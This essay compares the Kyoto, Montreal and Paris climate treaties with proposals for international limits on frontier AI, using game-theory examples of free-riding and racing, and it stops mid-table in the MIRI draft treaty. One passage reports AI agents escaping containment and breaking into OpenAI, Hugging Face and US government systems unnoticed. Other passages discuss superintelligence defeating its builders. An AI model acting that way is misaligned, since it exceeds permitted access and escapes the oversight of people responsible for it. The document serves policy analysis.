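# Climate treaties such as the Kyoto Protocol as a model for governing dangerous AI development

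## The climate treaties and the AI problem they are compared with

The Kyoto Protocol is a 1997 treaty under which rich states promised to limit their greenhouse gas emissions. Developing states took on no limits, and the United States never ratified it. People who want governments to restrain dangerous AI development look to Kyoto and similar treaties, some for a precedent and some for a warning, because AI raises a question that Kyoto raised from the start, which is whether limits accepted by only some states do anything more than constrain those states.

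Fauchet (2026), in *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises*, thinks American guardrails would be "symbolic at best" if China and Europe followed different rules or none. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that restraint is rational for a state only if it is confident enough that the other side is also constrained. A state that cut its emissions alone risked losing money and trade, while one that slows its AI work alone may also fear for its security. This difference is one reason to examine the climate treaties part by part before accepting or rejecting the comparison.

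### Four agreements on the atmosphere

A treaty binds only its parties, the states that have joined it and not withdrawn.

Governments adopted the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change, the parent treaty of the climate agreements, in May 1992, and it came into force in March 1994. It has 198 parties (197 states and one regional organisation), according to the secretariat's guide *United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change*. It aims to hold greenhouse gases at a level that prevents "dangerous" human interference with the climate, but gives no figure for what counts as dangerous. It imposes light duties on its parties. Industrialised parties were to bring their emissions back to 1990 levels by 2000 and file an inventory every year, while developing parties report less often, and only if they receive money for it. The United States gave notice in February 2026 that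 it is leaving, but it remains a party until 27 February 2027, according to the United Nations' notice *United States of America* (2026). Unless others follow, it will then be the only UN member outside the convention, as the magazine Resources observed in *America’s Great Global Governance Withdrawal Risks Global Climate Action*.

The Kyoto Protocol set numerical targets to carry out the convention's general aim. Governments adopted it on 11 December 1997, and it came into force more than seven years later, on 16 February 2005. UNFCCC's *The Kyoto Protocol* lists 192 parties, but only 37 industrialised and formerly communist states and the European Union had binding targets. These averaged a 5 per cent cut from 1990 levels over the years 2008 to 2012. The negotiators deliberately left most parties without targets because developed countries were largely responsible for the greenhouse gas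 already in the air. The states with targets had to monitor their emissions and answer to a compliance system, and they could meet part of their target by paying for reductions elsewhere. In Doha in 2012, the parties agreed on a second round, with cuts of at least 18 per cent from 1990 levels between 2013 and 2020 for a somewhat different set of states. It needed 144 acceptances and came into force on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period it covered. Fauchet expects any AI standard agreed today to need revision within a year or two, so an AI treaty that took as long as Kyoto to come into force would be several revisions out of date by then.

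The Montreal Protocol, by contrast, controls chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other manufactured chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which screens out ultraviolet light. It builds on a framework convention of 1985, much as Kyoto builds on the convention of 1992. It opened for signature in 1987 and took effect in 1989, according to the Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol*. It set hard limits on producing and consuming the chemicals, tightened them over time, and banned trade in the chemicals with non-parties. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* presents these as the features that curbed free-riding. Every state has joined. Developing states have commitments of their own, and a fund that had received nearly $5.1 billion by May 2023 helps them comply. The protocol now covers nearly 100 ozone-depleting substances, and the UN Environment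 Programme's *Facts and figures on ozone protection* puts the share already phased out at 99 per cent. If compliance continues, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over the Antarctic.

Many authors hold up the Montreal Protocol as the treaty Kyoto should have been, although it is not a climate treaty. Most of the chemicals it controls also warm the planet, and the economist Scott Barrett concluded that it had done more against climate change than Kyoto set out to do. *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty* (Barrett 2010) calls it "a model of success". Barrett attributes the difference to enforcement. *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett 2008) argues that a climate treaty has to make states both join and comply, and that tightening Kyoto's limits without doing both would have achieved little.

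In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2011), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein compares the United States' ready acceptance of the Montreal Protocol with its rejection of Kyoto, and attributes the difference to the perceived costs and benefits of each. If he is right, Montreal's clauses deserve less credit for its success, and copying them for AI would do little until the leading states believed they would gain more than they lost from a limit. Daniel Magraw, replying to Sunstein, objected that the comparison understates how different the two environmental problems are. His objection applies more strongly to comparisons with AI, because industry found replacements for CFCs, whereas nobody has a harmless substitute that can do what the most capable AI systems do.

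Governments abandoned negotiated targets in the Paris Agreement, which they adopted on 12 December 2015. It came into force on 4 November 2016, after at least 55 countries with at least 55 per cent of the world's emissions had ratified it. UNFCCC's *The Paris Agreement* lists 194 parties as of January 2026. Their shared goal is to keep warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels and to try for 1.5°C. Each party, rich or poor, sets its own target, replaces it every five years with a stronger one, and reports on its progress. Parties are legally required to prepare a target and take domestic measures towards it, but not to reach it, and UNFCCC's *Key aspects of the Paris Agreement* describes the compliance mechanism as "non-adversarial and non-punitive". This kind of arrangement is usually called pledge and review.

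This freedom probably brought in states that Kyoto's negotiated targets had put off, as the Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* argues, but it also lets states promise little. The United States has left Paris twice. It rejoined in 2021 after the first exit, and the second took effect on 27 January 2026, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program. No other country has left. When governments negotiated Paris, the world was heading for 3.7 to 4.8°C of warming by 2100, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *COP31 in Turkey* puts the figure under current policies at about 2.8°C. It credits policy changes and the growth of clean energy, especially solar, but it is hard to tell how much of either the agreement caused.

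### What an AI treaty would have to deal with

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, so the systems it covers change as the technology improves. Developers train these systems with software that adjusts a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, until the system performs well on its training data. Compute is the computing power used to train or run an AI system, and it can be measured in operations (single calculations) or in the chips that perform them. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter on AI risks, attribute the steady growth in capability to more compute, more data and better algorithms. Of these three, compute is the closest equivalent to a tonne of carbon dioxide and the first candidate for a treaty limit, because it requires chips, buildings and electricity, while data and algorithms can be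 sent as files.

Many developers keep the weights of their best models on their own servers and sell access. Others release models with open weights, publishing the trained parameters so that anyone can copy and alter them. Users can then remove any safeguards the developer built in, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Emitted carbon dioxide is also hard to recover, but it does not multiply as copies of a model can.

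Dangerous AI development means building AI that could cause mass harm through misuse, through loss of human control, or by provoking conflict between states. Grey and Segerie divide the risks slightly differently, into misuse, misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals their makers did not intend), and "systemic" risks such as mass unemployment and the concentration of power. They treat competition as something that makes all of these risks worse. A treaty on frontier AI would affect unemployment only incidentally. Conflict belongs on the list as a separate risk because states have always made treaties about war and the fear of it.

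The most familiar of these dangers is misuse, in which AI makes it easier for someone to do deliberate harm. Grey and Segerie worry that one determined person with AI help could do what used to take a team of experts and a lot of money, such as designing a pathogen. Mahmood (2026), in *The AI accord leaves weapons out*, mentions evidence of attempts to use Claude, the AI model of the American company Anthropic, for bioweapons research. Mahmood lists this among the reasons why the heads of leading AI companies called for slower development in September 2026, but gives no details of who tried or how far they got.

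In a loss of control, an AI system acts in ways its developers did not choose and fail to stop, even if nobody intends harm. Several small cases occurred in 2026, all involving agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own. Mahmood recounts that agents escaped containment and broke into OpenAI's systems and Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI has also acknowledged that around the middle of the year its agents got into sites run by two US government bodies, the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the financial markets. Görgen (2026) adds in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* that the company did not notice. None of these cases caused mass harm, but they matter for a treaty because a government can hardly report to others what the developer itself has missed.

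AI could also bring states into conflict, most plausibly if one feared what a rival's next system would make possible and attacked before that system was ready. No known case fits that description, and the closest comes from a war that AI did not cause. On 8 October 2026 a Ukrainian drone attack set fire to a data centre of Yandex, the Russian technology company, and halted it; Meduza's *Ukraine strikes Yandex data center housing two of the company’s supercomputers* (2026) reported no injuries. Two weeks later, Fortune's *This effectively sets Russia far behind in the AI race* (2026) put the number of Russian data centres hit at three. The strikes show that a state at war will treat its enemy's compute as a target, but they are weak evidence about what would start a war, because Russia and Ukraine were already bombing each other's vital infrastructure.

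Loss of control and conflict between states give governments different reasons to sign a treaty. An AI system out of control threatens the country that built it along with everyone else, so even a government that does not care about its neighbours has reason to avoid one. The danger of conflict comes from one state's lead in AI, because whatever makes that state feel secure alarms the other.

### Two states and the other 190

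At the end of 2026, American companies build the most capable AI systems and Chinese companies are some months behind. Mahmood cites estimates of six to twelve months and puts Russia as much as four years behind. Mahmood also says that China produces only about 4 per cent as much AI compute as the United States and gets most of its computing power from American chips that it smuggles in or rents remotely. Mahmood gives no sources for these figures, so they are best read as order-of-magnitude estimates.

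An AI treaty would therefore depend on far fewer countries than a climate treaty does. The Paris Agreement needed ratification by 55 countries and coverage of 55 per cent of emissions before it could take effect, because emissions come from everywhere. The United States and China account for nearly all frontier AI development, so a treaty signed by 190 other countries would cover almost none of it. Needing only two countries should make bargaining simpler, and AI risk was at the top of the agenda for a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). But it also makes a refusal by either country far more damaging. Kyoto could take effect without the United States and still cut some emissions in Europe and Japan, whereas an AI treaty without the United States or without China might leave half of frontier development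 unrestricted. Other states still matter, mainly because once a developer in either country publishes a strong model with open weights, governments and private groups elsewhere have it too, without having trained anything.

Opinions on what to do about this fall roughly into four camps. The first would copy a climate treaty. The Harvard International Review argues for an AI version of the Paris Agreement, and *World Needs U.N. Convention on AI* (Tamminen, 2026) invokes climate change to call for a convention. The second would take only parts of the climate system. According to the Harvard International Review, most experts who compare the two fields would start with a scientific body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for governments, rather than with a treaty. The third draws on other fields. Mahmood describes American policy hawks who want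 an accord with China modelled on arms control, and *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (Robinson and Üzümcü, 2026) draws on the record with nuclear weapons and infectious diseases. The fourth expects rivals to press on whatever anyone signs, and would give up on prevention, which tries to stop people from building or releasing a dangerous AI system, in favour of defence, which tries to reduce the harm such a system does once it exists.

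## Why states free-ride on emissions cuts and why they race in AI

The prediction that rivals will keep racing to develop AI whatever they have signed is a claim about incentives, and economists have examined the same claim about emissions since at least 1994. No outside power can make a sovereign state join a treaty or keep to it, so a treaty can last only if it is self-enforcing, meaning that no party gains by leaving and no non-party gains by joining. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) found in two models that such a treaty does little to improve on what states would do without one when many countries share the resource.

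The obstacle to cutting emissions is free-riding, which means benefiting from others' restraint without restraining oneself. A cut in emissions slows warming everywhere, including in states that have cut nothing, so each state would prefer that others make the cuts.

### Ten states and one atmosphere

*A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett 1998) gives a version that needs very little mathematics. All states are alike, and each either abates, cutting its emissions by one fixed unit, or does not. If z states abate, each of them gets dz − c, and each of the other states gets bz. Here c is the cost of a state's own cut, d is the value of each cut to a state that abates, and b is its value to a state that does not. In the simplest case, b equals d, so a cut is worth the same to everyone.

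Barrett worked an example with five states, of which two join, but an example with ten makes the gap between individual and collective interests clearer. Suppose that a cut costs the state making it 3.5 and is worth 1 to each of the ten. A state that cuts alone loses 2.5, while the other nine gain 9 between them. The world is 6.5 better off, but no state has a reason to make the cut. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do, although all of them would be better off if they all cooperated.

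Barrett assumes that the parties to a treaty decide together, choose whatever is best for them as a group, and keep their promises. If k parties all abate, each gets k − 3.5, and if none abates, each gets 0. Three parties would each lose 0.5 by abating, so they would not abate, while four would each gain 0.5. The treaty therefore cuts emissions only once it has four parties, and the table shows why it stops growing at four.

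| Parties that abate | Each party gets | Each non-party gets | A party that left would get | Total for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 4 | 0 | 26 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 5 | 4 | 32.5 |
| 9 | 5.5 | 9 | 8 | 58.5 |
| 10 | 6.5 | – | 9 | 65 |

If one of the four parties left, the other three would stop abating and the leaver would get nothing instead of 0.5, so no party leaves. None of the six non-parties joins either, because a fifth party would get 1.5 instead of the 4 it gets by staying out. Four states therefore do all the abating, and the total gain is 26, compared with 65 under full cooperation. *Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements*, which applies the theory to infectious diseases, describes the mechanism as a carrot and a stick, because the coalition does more when a state joins and less when one leaves, though doing less also hurts the coalition itself.

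The ten states could try to hold together by threatening to stop cutting emissions if any of them left. But once one had left, the other nine would each get 5.5 by continuing to cut and 0 by stopping, so they would continue. Knowing this, a state would leave and get 9 instead of 6.5. Barrett gives a real example in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), where he notes that the other countries were willing to implement Kyoto even after the United States had refused to take part.

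The model assumes that every party complies, yet cooperation still shrinks to four states. Barrett concludes that the hard part of a treaty is getting states to join. A treaty that can credibly deter a party from leaving can also deter it from smaller breaches, because no breach does more harm than leaving.

Barrett concludes that states cooperate least where they have the most to gain from it. If a cut cost 8.5, nine states would join and the treaty would deliver 13.5 of a possible 15. If it cost only 1.5, two states would join and deliver 17 of a possible 85. When cuts are cheap, even a tiny group finds it worthwhile to keep making them, so a state can leave a larger group without the others stopping their cuts. In one of his examples all 150 states cooperate, but only because a cut costs 149 times what it brings each of them, and each state gains just 1.

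Barrett explains the Montreal Protocol in these terms. Industrial states gained so much from banning ozone-depleting chemicals that each would have done it alone, so cooperation had little to add. The treaty had to make the ban attractive to poorer states and keep production from moving to non-parties. Its trade penalties on states that stayed out helped with both. This account is closer to Sunstein's explanation of Montreal, which relies mainly on perceived costs and benefits, than Barrett's later emphasis on enforcement would suggest.

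Real states differ from one another, but research that allows for this is not much more optimistic. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026) still attributes the "grim result" to free-riding. It applies the two tests used above, whether any party wants to leave and whether any non-party wants to join, which economists had used in 1983 to study price-fixing cartels. It also reports that Pavlova and de Zeeuw (2013), who allowed costs and benefits to differ between countries, found large stable coalitions, but only ones whose extra members contributed little. Kyoto somewhat resembles these coalitions, since most of its parties had no binding targets.

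### Where dangerous AI differs from emissions

Climate change is what Barrett calls an aggregate-effort problem (in some of his work, a "summation" problem). Only the total matters, so a tonne cut in one state is as good as a tonne cut in another, and a free-rider spoils only part of the result. In a weakest-link problem, by contrast, the outcome depends on whoever does least. His usual example is smallpox, which could return from any country that still had it. According to Resources' *Why we need to focus on global public goods*, the last endemic case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and failing to isolate that one patient could have kept the disease circulating.

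Dangerous AI development looks more like smallpox than carbon dioxide. If one AI system that escapes control can cause a disaster, other developers' caution does not make that disaster less severe, though having fewer developers still reduces the chance of an accident. Suppose that each of ten developers ran an independent 10 per cent risk of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster would be 65 per cent, and if four of the ten stopped, it would still be 47 per cent. Those four would face that risk despite giving up whatever benefits AI might have brought them.

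In weakest-link problems, free-riding can lose its appeal. When every other country had eliminated smallpox, the last one had a strong reason to do the same, because it could then stop vaccinating. The International Task Force on Global Public Goods puts the extra cost of eradication at about $100 million over ten years and the saving at about $1.35 billion a year. Some poor countries lacked the means to eliminate the disease, but money could fix that. A state that keeps building dangerous AI has the means to do so and expects to gain from it, so paying it to stop would be much harder. Barrett's *Why Cooperate?* covers "mutual restraint" in a separate chapter from weakest links and aggregate efforts, and AI limits probably belong in that category as much as in the weakest-link category with smallpox.

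Barrett's remarks on bioterrorism may be a better guide to how states would behave. He treats defence against a biological attack as a weakest-link problem, because a pathogen released anywhere threatens everyone. Each country gets only a fraction of the benefit of its own prevention and cannot count on the others. He therefore expects countries to spend too little on prevention and more on limiting the damage, for example by stockpiling vaccines.

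Part of the AI problem resembles the free-riding problem that Kyoto faced. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) points out that everyone benefits from safety measures while whoever takes them bears the cost, so states and companies are tempted to leave them to others. A large enough state might still fund safety research alone because its own share of the benefit would cover the cost. The paper also warns that some safety work advances AI capabilities, which makes a government reluctant to share it with a rival. Methods for cutting emissions don't raise this concern.

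The more serious difference is that free-riding on AI limits can harm the states that observe them. In the ten-state example, the six free-riders gain 4 each without making the four parties any worse off. A state that ignores AI limits, however, gets ahead of the states that observe them, and if AI matters for military power, its lead leaves them weaker.

An AI treaty has the advantage that frontier AI is mostly a matter for two states, the United States and China. In Barrett's model, two states can always achieve full cooperation, but three may already be too many. If Canada stops cleaning up the Great Lakes, for example, the United States no longer gains by cleaning up alone, so its threat to stop as well is believable. But the injured side in the Great Lakes can still retaliate the following year, and it is less clear that a state that has lost an AI race could do the same.

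### Two states and a chance of catastrophe

A second example shows how the incentive to race depends on the danger. Two states each choose to restrain their AI development or to race. If both restrain, each gets 3. If either races, there is a probability p of a catastrophe in which each state loses 20, even if only one raced. Without a catastrophe, a state that races alone gets 5 and the other gets −2. If both race, each gets 2, again assuming no catastrophe. The numbers are invented, and only their order and rough size matter.

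| What a state gets on average | In general | If p = 2% | If p = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| It races alone | 5 − 25p | 4.5 | 0 |
| Both race | 2 − 22p | 1.56 | −2.4 |
| It restrains alone | −2 − 18p | −2.36 | −5.6 |

If the other state restrains, racing is better than restraining only if 5 − 25p is more than 3, which means p must be below 8 per cent. At 2 per cent, the states are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 1.56, when they would each get 3 if both restrained.

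Above 8 per cent a state no longer wants to race against a rival that is holding back, so mutual restraint is stable. Mutual racing is also stable, because a state that holds back while its rival races faces the same risk of catastrophe and loses the race as well. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma, in which both players prefer to cooperate but each will do so only if it expects the other to.

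How much a state must trust its rival depends on p. When p is 20 per cent, a state should restrain itself if it is at least 52 per cent sure that its rival will do the same. At 10 per cent it has to be 88 per cent sure, and at 8 per cent it has to be certain. Greater danger therefore makes restraint easier to agree on, provided that both governments believe in the danger.

That proviso is the example's largest omission, because the example gives both states the same p. Suppose one government puts the risk at 20 per cent and the other at 5. The optimistic one expects 3.75 from racing alone, which is better than 3, so it races. The worried one foresees this and races too, although by its own estimate it now expects −2.4. Merely suspecting that the other state is optimistic may be enough to make it race. Estimates do change, at least among developers. Wagman reports that Dario Amodei, the head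 of Anthropic, called in September 2026 for "pacing the frontier", citing AI's growing role in AI development and the Hugging Face break-in. His call does not show whether either government has revised its own estimate.

Experiments on climate cooperation suggest that groups are less likely to prevent a loss when they don't know exactly how much abatement is needed. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, describe one by Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg. Players in groups of ten could buy units of abatement, and each lost €15 if the group's total fell below a threshold. When the threshold was fixed at 150, 80 per cent of groups reached it. When players knew only that it lay between 145 and 155, 40 per cent of groups avoided the loss, and when the range was 140 to 160, none did. *Collapse, social tipping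 dynamics, and framing climate change* explains that uncertainty about the threshold turns the game back into a prisoner's dilemma, because players can't tell whether their own contributions will make the difference.

Hurlstone and colleagues then ran a longer game with 240 people, in which some groups got a warning halfway through that narrowed the range. A warning accurate to within 10 per cent improved cooperation, though not reliably, and one accurate to within 30 per cent did not help. The results of both experiments apply to AI only by analogy, because the players were unsure how much effort would be enough, whereas governments disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is. The results are still discouraging, because estimates of AI risk differ by far more than 10 per cent.

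The example also assumes that a second racer adds nothing to the danger. If a second racer doubled the risk from 20 to 40 per cent, each state would get −6.8 if both raced, but −5.6 if it held back while its rival raced. Restraint would then be the better choice whatever the rival did. Two competing programmes might well be more than twice as dangerous as one, since competition gives each state a reason to skimp on precautions, but nobody has measured this.

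The two real states are also in unequal positions. American developers are ahead, so the United States would give up more by stopping. In the satirical dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a supporter of a pause argues that China has the stronger incentive to agree because it is losing. The model also leaves out war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to escalate into war, which would harm both states even if no AI system ever misbehaved.

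### The argument that a race defeats itself

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the two leading states are in a trust dilemma over superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. For the sake of argument, they accept two assumptions made by people who want the United States to build it first. One is that the first state to have superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage that overcomes even a rival's nuclear deterrent. The other is that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. Katzke and Futerman argue that three dangers follow from these assumptions.

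The first risk of racing is war. A nuclear power that saw its rival about to gain a decisive advantage would have good reason to attack the data centres and chip factories before the project was finished. The racing state could avoid an attack only if its rival did not understand the stakes, did not know how far the project had got, or expected to win. Katzke and Futerman argue that none of these conditions would help. A rival that did not understand the stakes would not be racing, so there would be no race to win. A project of that size would be hard to hide. And a rival that expected to win would have to be so close behind that neither side had time for caution.

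The state that wins the race could also lose control of its system. A system able to defeat every army in the world could defeat the army of the state that built it. Its advantage would be decisive only if it improved too fast for other states to catch up, which would probably be too fast for anyone to work out how to control it. Even if the state kept control, the few people in charge of the system would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign states, so winning the race could end a country's democracy.

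Katzke and Futerman therefore conclude that each state would prefer not to build superintelligence as long as it believed the other would not. Others have reached similar conclusions. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) presents the case for racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people in every area, as a prisoner's dilemma. It rejects that case, partly because racing makes the opponent more likely to race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest alone could lead countries to a moratorium.

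The argument works against people who hold both assumptions, but it is weaker than it seems. Assuming a decisive advantage makes both a catastrophe and losing the race worse. Katzke and Futerman themselves treat complete military domination by a rival as being as bad as losing control of the AI. In the two-state example, that changes the payoff for restraining alone from −2 to −20, the same as for a catastrophe. With p at 20 per cent, the confidence a state needs in its rival's restraint then rises from 52 to 85 per cent. The risk of war lowers the confidence needed, because it makes mutual racing worse too, but the paper's claim that checks on compliance could be "far from perfect" still looks optimistic.

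One of the paper's own illustrations points in the same direction. It imagines a United States on the verge of superintelligence that sees a 10 per cent risk of losing control of it, and a 20 per cent risk that China will build it if America does not. If the two outcomes are equally bad, a state that cares only about its survival goes ahead. (The paper's table of payoffs is no help here. Read in the usual order, it makes cooperation the better choice even against a rival that races, which contradicts the text.)

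Katzke and Futerman's conclusion is also too narrow to support a treaty on frontier AI. They think arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed because its military and civilian uses are so hard to tell apart, and they defend a ban only on superintelligence. If AI brings military advantage gradually, the dangers they describe are smaller, but their argument for stopping is also weaker.

### The argument that pausing always loses

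The opposing view is that a state which pauses loses no matter what. The online essay *Why I Think Pause is Impossible* calls a pause a "robustly dominated strategy", meaning that some other strategy does better whatever the other side does. According to the essay, no rational state could choose to pause, however dangerous it believed superintelligence to be.

The essay's argument for this result uses minimax regret, the rule of choosing the option whose largest possible regret is smallest, because a state cannot know how likely its rival is to cheat or to succeed. If the state pauses and its rival secretly reaches superintelligence, the state falls permanently under the rival's power. If it cheats and the rival finds out, it suffers sanctions or perhaps a military strike, which is painful but limited. The second regret is smaller, so under this rule the state should cheat.

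The answer depends on the payoffs, so this is not dominance. The comparison omits the possibility that the cheating state builds superintelligence and then loses control of it. In the two-state example, a state that restrains itself while its rival races could regret it by at most 4, while a state that races against a restrained rival could regret it by 25p − 2. If a state cannot rule out a p of 24 per cent or more, it should restrain itself under the essay's own rule. Other payoffs would make the essay right. If a state that restrains itself alone loses 20 instead of 2, racing minimises regret unless p might be as high as 96 per cent. The word "dominated" therefore obscures the actual disagreement, which is about whether losing to a rival would be nearly as bad as losing control of the AI.

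A reader made the same objection in a comment on the essay, saying that a state has no reason to cheat if cheating leaves it worse off too. The author conceded that in that case the prize is "a lottery rather than a clear reward", but argued that alignment risks make the problem harder to solve because outsiders cannot tell whether a rival is using its computers for safety research or to cheat.

Many versions of the argument also make a simpler mistake: they assume that a state would pause alone. In the two-state example, restraint is the wrong reply to a racing rival whenever p is below 1, and supporters of a pause mostly agree. *Every Debate On Pausing AI* quotes the campaign group Pause AI and the researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and David Krueger, all of whom want a pause that includes China. A state would lose by pausing alone, which does not count against that proposal but does show why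 it needs a way to check on the other side.

The essay is more convincing when it argues that a pause gives the lead to whoever is most willing to break it. This fits the two-state example, in which the government with the lower estimate of p races first, so the state most likely to cheat is also the most likely to be careless.

The two problems also differ in timing. States that deal with each other repeatedly can cooperate because each fears what the other will do next time. According to the essay, an AI race may have no next time, because once one state's AI improves faster than anyone can follow, its rivals can only give in and cannot punish it. With emissions, states can still respond after a breach. *Resources* noted, as governments began to plan for Kyoto's successor, that Canada was more than 30 per cent above its Kyoto limit. That was a serious failure, but it gave Canada no lasting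 power over the other parties, and they had years to respond. In AI, a state that discovers cheating early can resume its own work and lose little, while one that discovers it late may have no useful response. The United States and China could therefore restrain each other only if each expected to discover the other's cheating before it produced a decisive lead.

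## What a treaty limits and how compliance is checked

A state's chance of catching a rival's cheating in time depends largely on what the treaty limits, because some things are much easier to measure than others. Negotiators often settle for limiting what they can check. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, but not underground, where tests were hard to detect. Kyoto's negotiators chose to limit tonnes of greenhouse gas, which governments could estimate fairly well from records they already kept. Most proposals for AI would limit compute, which is a much less direct measure of danger than tonnes of greenhouse gas.

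### Kyoto's limit

Each state's limit was based on its emissions in a base year. Most states used 1990, although several formerly communist ones chose an earlier year. Any state could use 1995 for certain fluorinated industrial gases. The protocol covered six gases or families of gases. Governments converted them into tonnes of carbon dioxide according to how much they warm the planet over a century, so a tonne of methane counted as 21 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

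Negotiators then bargained over a percentage for each state. The 15 members of the European Union promised a joint cut of 8 per cent, and Japan promised 6. Russia and Ukraine only had to stay at their 1990 level, and Australia could emit 8 per cent more. A state that had emitted 100 million tonnes in 1990 and promised an 8 per cent cut could emit an average of 92 million tonnes a year from 2008 to 2012. It received 460 million allowances for those five years and needed one for every tonne it emitted.

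States could trade these allowances. If the state in the example emitted 480 million tonnes, it could buy the missing 20 million allowances from a state that had some to spare, or earn credits by paying for projects that cut emissions abroad. The climate effect depends only on total emissions, so trade could move the cuts to wherever they were cheapest. AI limits could hardly work this way, because caution in one state would not reduce the severity of a disaster caused by AI developed in another.

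The choice of base year gave some states far more emission allowances than they needed. The Soviet economy collapsed after 1990, and by the time of the Kyoto conference Russia's emissions had fallen by more than a third and Ukraine's by about half. Their targets let them return to the 1990 level, so both had a surplus without having done anything for the climate. Critics called this surplus "hot air", and Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen (2016), in *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol*, put it at 2.2 billion tonnes a year. An AI treaty that based each state's quota on the chips it already had would create a worse incentive, because a government that expected negotiations could stockpile chips first. A single ceiling for every state avoids this, though it would constrain the leading state the most.

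### Inventories and expert review

Governments could estimate emissions without a meter on every chimney. They multiplied the amount of each activity by an emission factor, the quantity of gas that one unit of the activity releases. Burning a tonne of hard coal releases about 2.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so a power station that burns a million tonnes of coal emits about 2.4 million tonnes. The sum of these estimates is a national inventory.

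Fuel use is simple to cross-check, because a country's production plus its imports, minus its exports and what it stored, must roughly equal what it burned. Tax offices, fuel companies and foreign customs services all record the same coal and oil, so a government that wanted to hide much of it would have to falsify several sets of records. The method still depends on decent statistics. In 2015 China, which had no Kyoto target, revised its figures for coal consumption in some earlier years upwards by as much as 17 per cent. Estimates for methane from livestock and nitrous oxide from soils are much rougher than those for fuel.

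Governments nominated experts, and the climate convention's secretariat chose teams from among them to review the yearly emissions inventory of every state with a target, sometimes visiting the country. The teams could ask for the underlying data, propose a cautious figure in place of a doubtful one, and refer serious problems to the protocol's compliance committee. In 2008, after reviewers questioned whether Greece could still produce a reliable inventory, the committee suspended the country from emissions trading for several months.

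These reviewers were auditors, and nobody expected them to look for secret power stations. A state had little reason to hide one, because the penalty for missing a target was weak. An AI agreement would need both auditors and people who look for what a government has left out of its declaration.

### What the limit achieved

On paper, all 36 countries that took part fully in the Kyoto Protocol complied, according to Shishlov and colleagues. That count leaves out the United States and Canada. Nine of the 36 emitted more than their limits but made up the difference with allowances or credits from elsewhere. As a group, the 36 beat their joint target by 2.4 billion tonnes a year. The final data weren't available until the end of 2015, three years after the period ended.

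Most of that margin was hot air, and the rules for counting forests and land use contributed another 0.4 billion tonnes. Shishlov and colleagues stress that removing either factor alone would not have put the parties over their joint limit. But the two together are larger than the whole margin.

Full compliance is weak evidence that Kyoto changed anything, since Russia would have complied without a treaty. Better evidence comes from the research network Climate Strategies, which reported that emissions in the European Union and Japan between 2008 and 2012 were at least 20 per cent below the central projections forecasters had made after 1997. But those forecasters could not have foreseen the 2008 financial crisis, which cut emissions regardless of policy.

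Economists have tried to isolate Kyoto's effect by comparing states with and without targets, but states that accept targets may already be inclined to cut emissions. Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr's *Kyoto and the Carbon Footprint of Nations* (2012) addresses this by using membership of the International Criminal Court to predict which states would take on a target. They reasoned that joining the court reflects a willingness to join treaties but has no effect of its own on emissions. They found that a target lowered a state's domestic emissions by about 7 per cent, but not the emissions caused by its consumption, because emissions from producing its imports offset the cut.

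Nada Maamoun's *The Kyoto protocol* (2019) reached the same 7 per cent by a different method. It used the emissions records of states without targets to estimate what each state with a target would have emitted without one. Christian Almer and Ralph Winkler's *Analyzing the effectiveness of international environmental policies* (2017) used a similar method and found little evidence of any reduction among the major emitters with targets. A modest effect on domestic emissions is therefore plausible but not certain.

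Meanwhile, the world's annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose by more than half between 1990 and 2012, or about 12 billion tonnes, mostly in states without targets. Even if the 7 per cent figure is right, it comes to well under a billion tonnes. A reduction that small still slows warming slightly, whereas equally partial restraint in AI might achieve nothing.

### What the MIRI draft would forbid

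One of the most detailed drafts of an AI treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation whose researchers expect superintelligence built with anything like current methods to kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out 15 articles with commentary. The first forbids developing superintelligence, defined as AI that could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". The United States and China would run the agreement through a two-member council, and a technical body would do the daily work.

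Nobody can test for that definition in advance. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what AI systems can do, but they note that developers cannot reliably predict the abilities of a model they have not yet trained. Article IV therefore limits compute instead:

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Over 10²⁴ | Banned |
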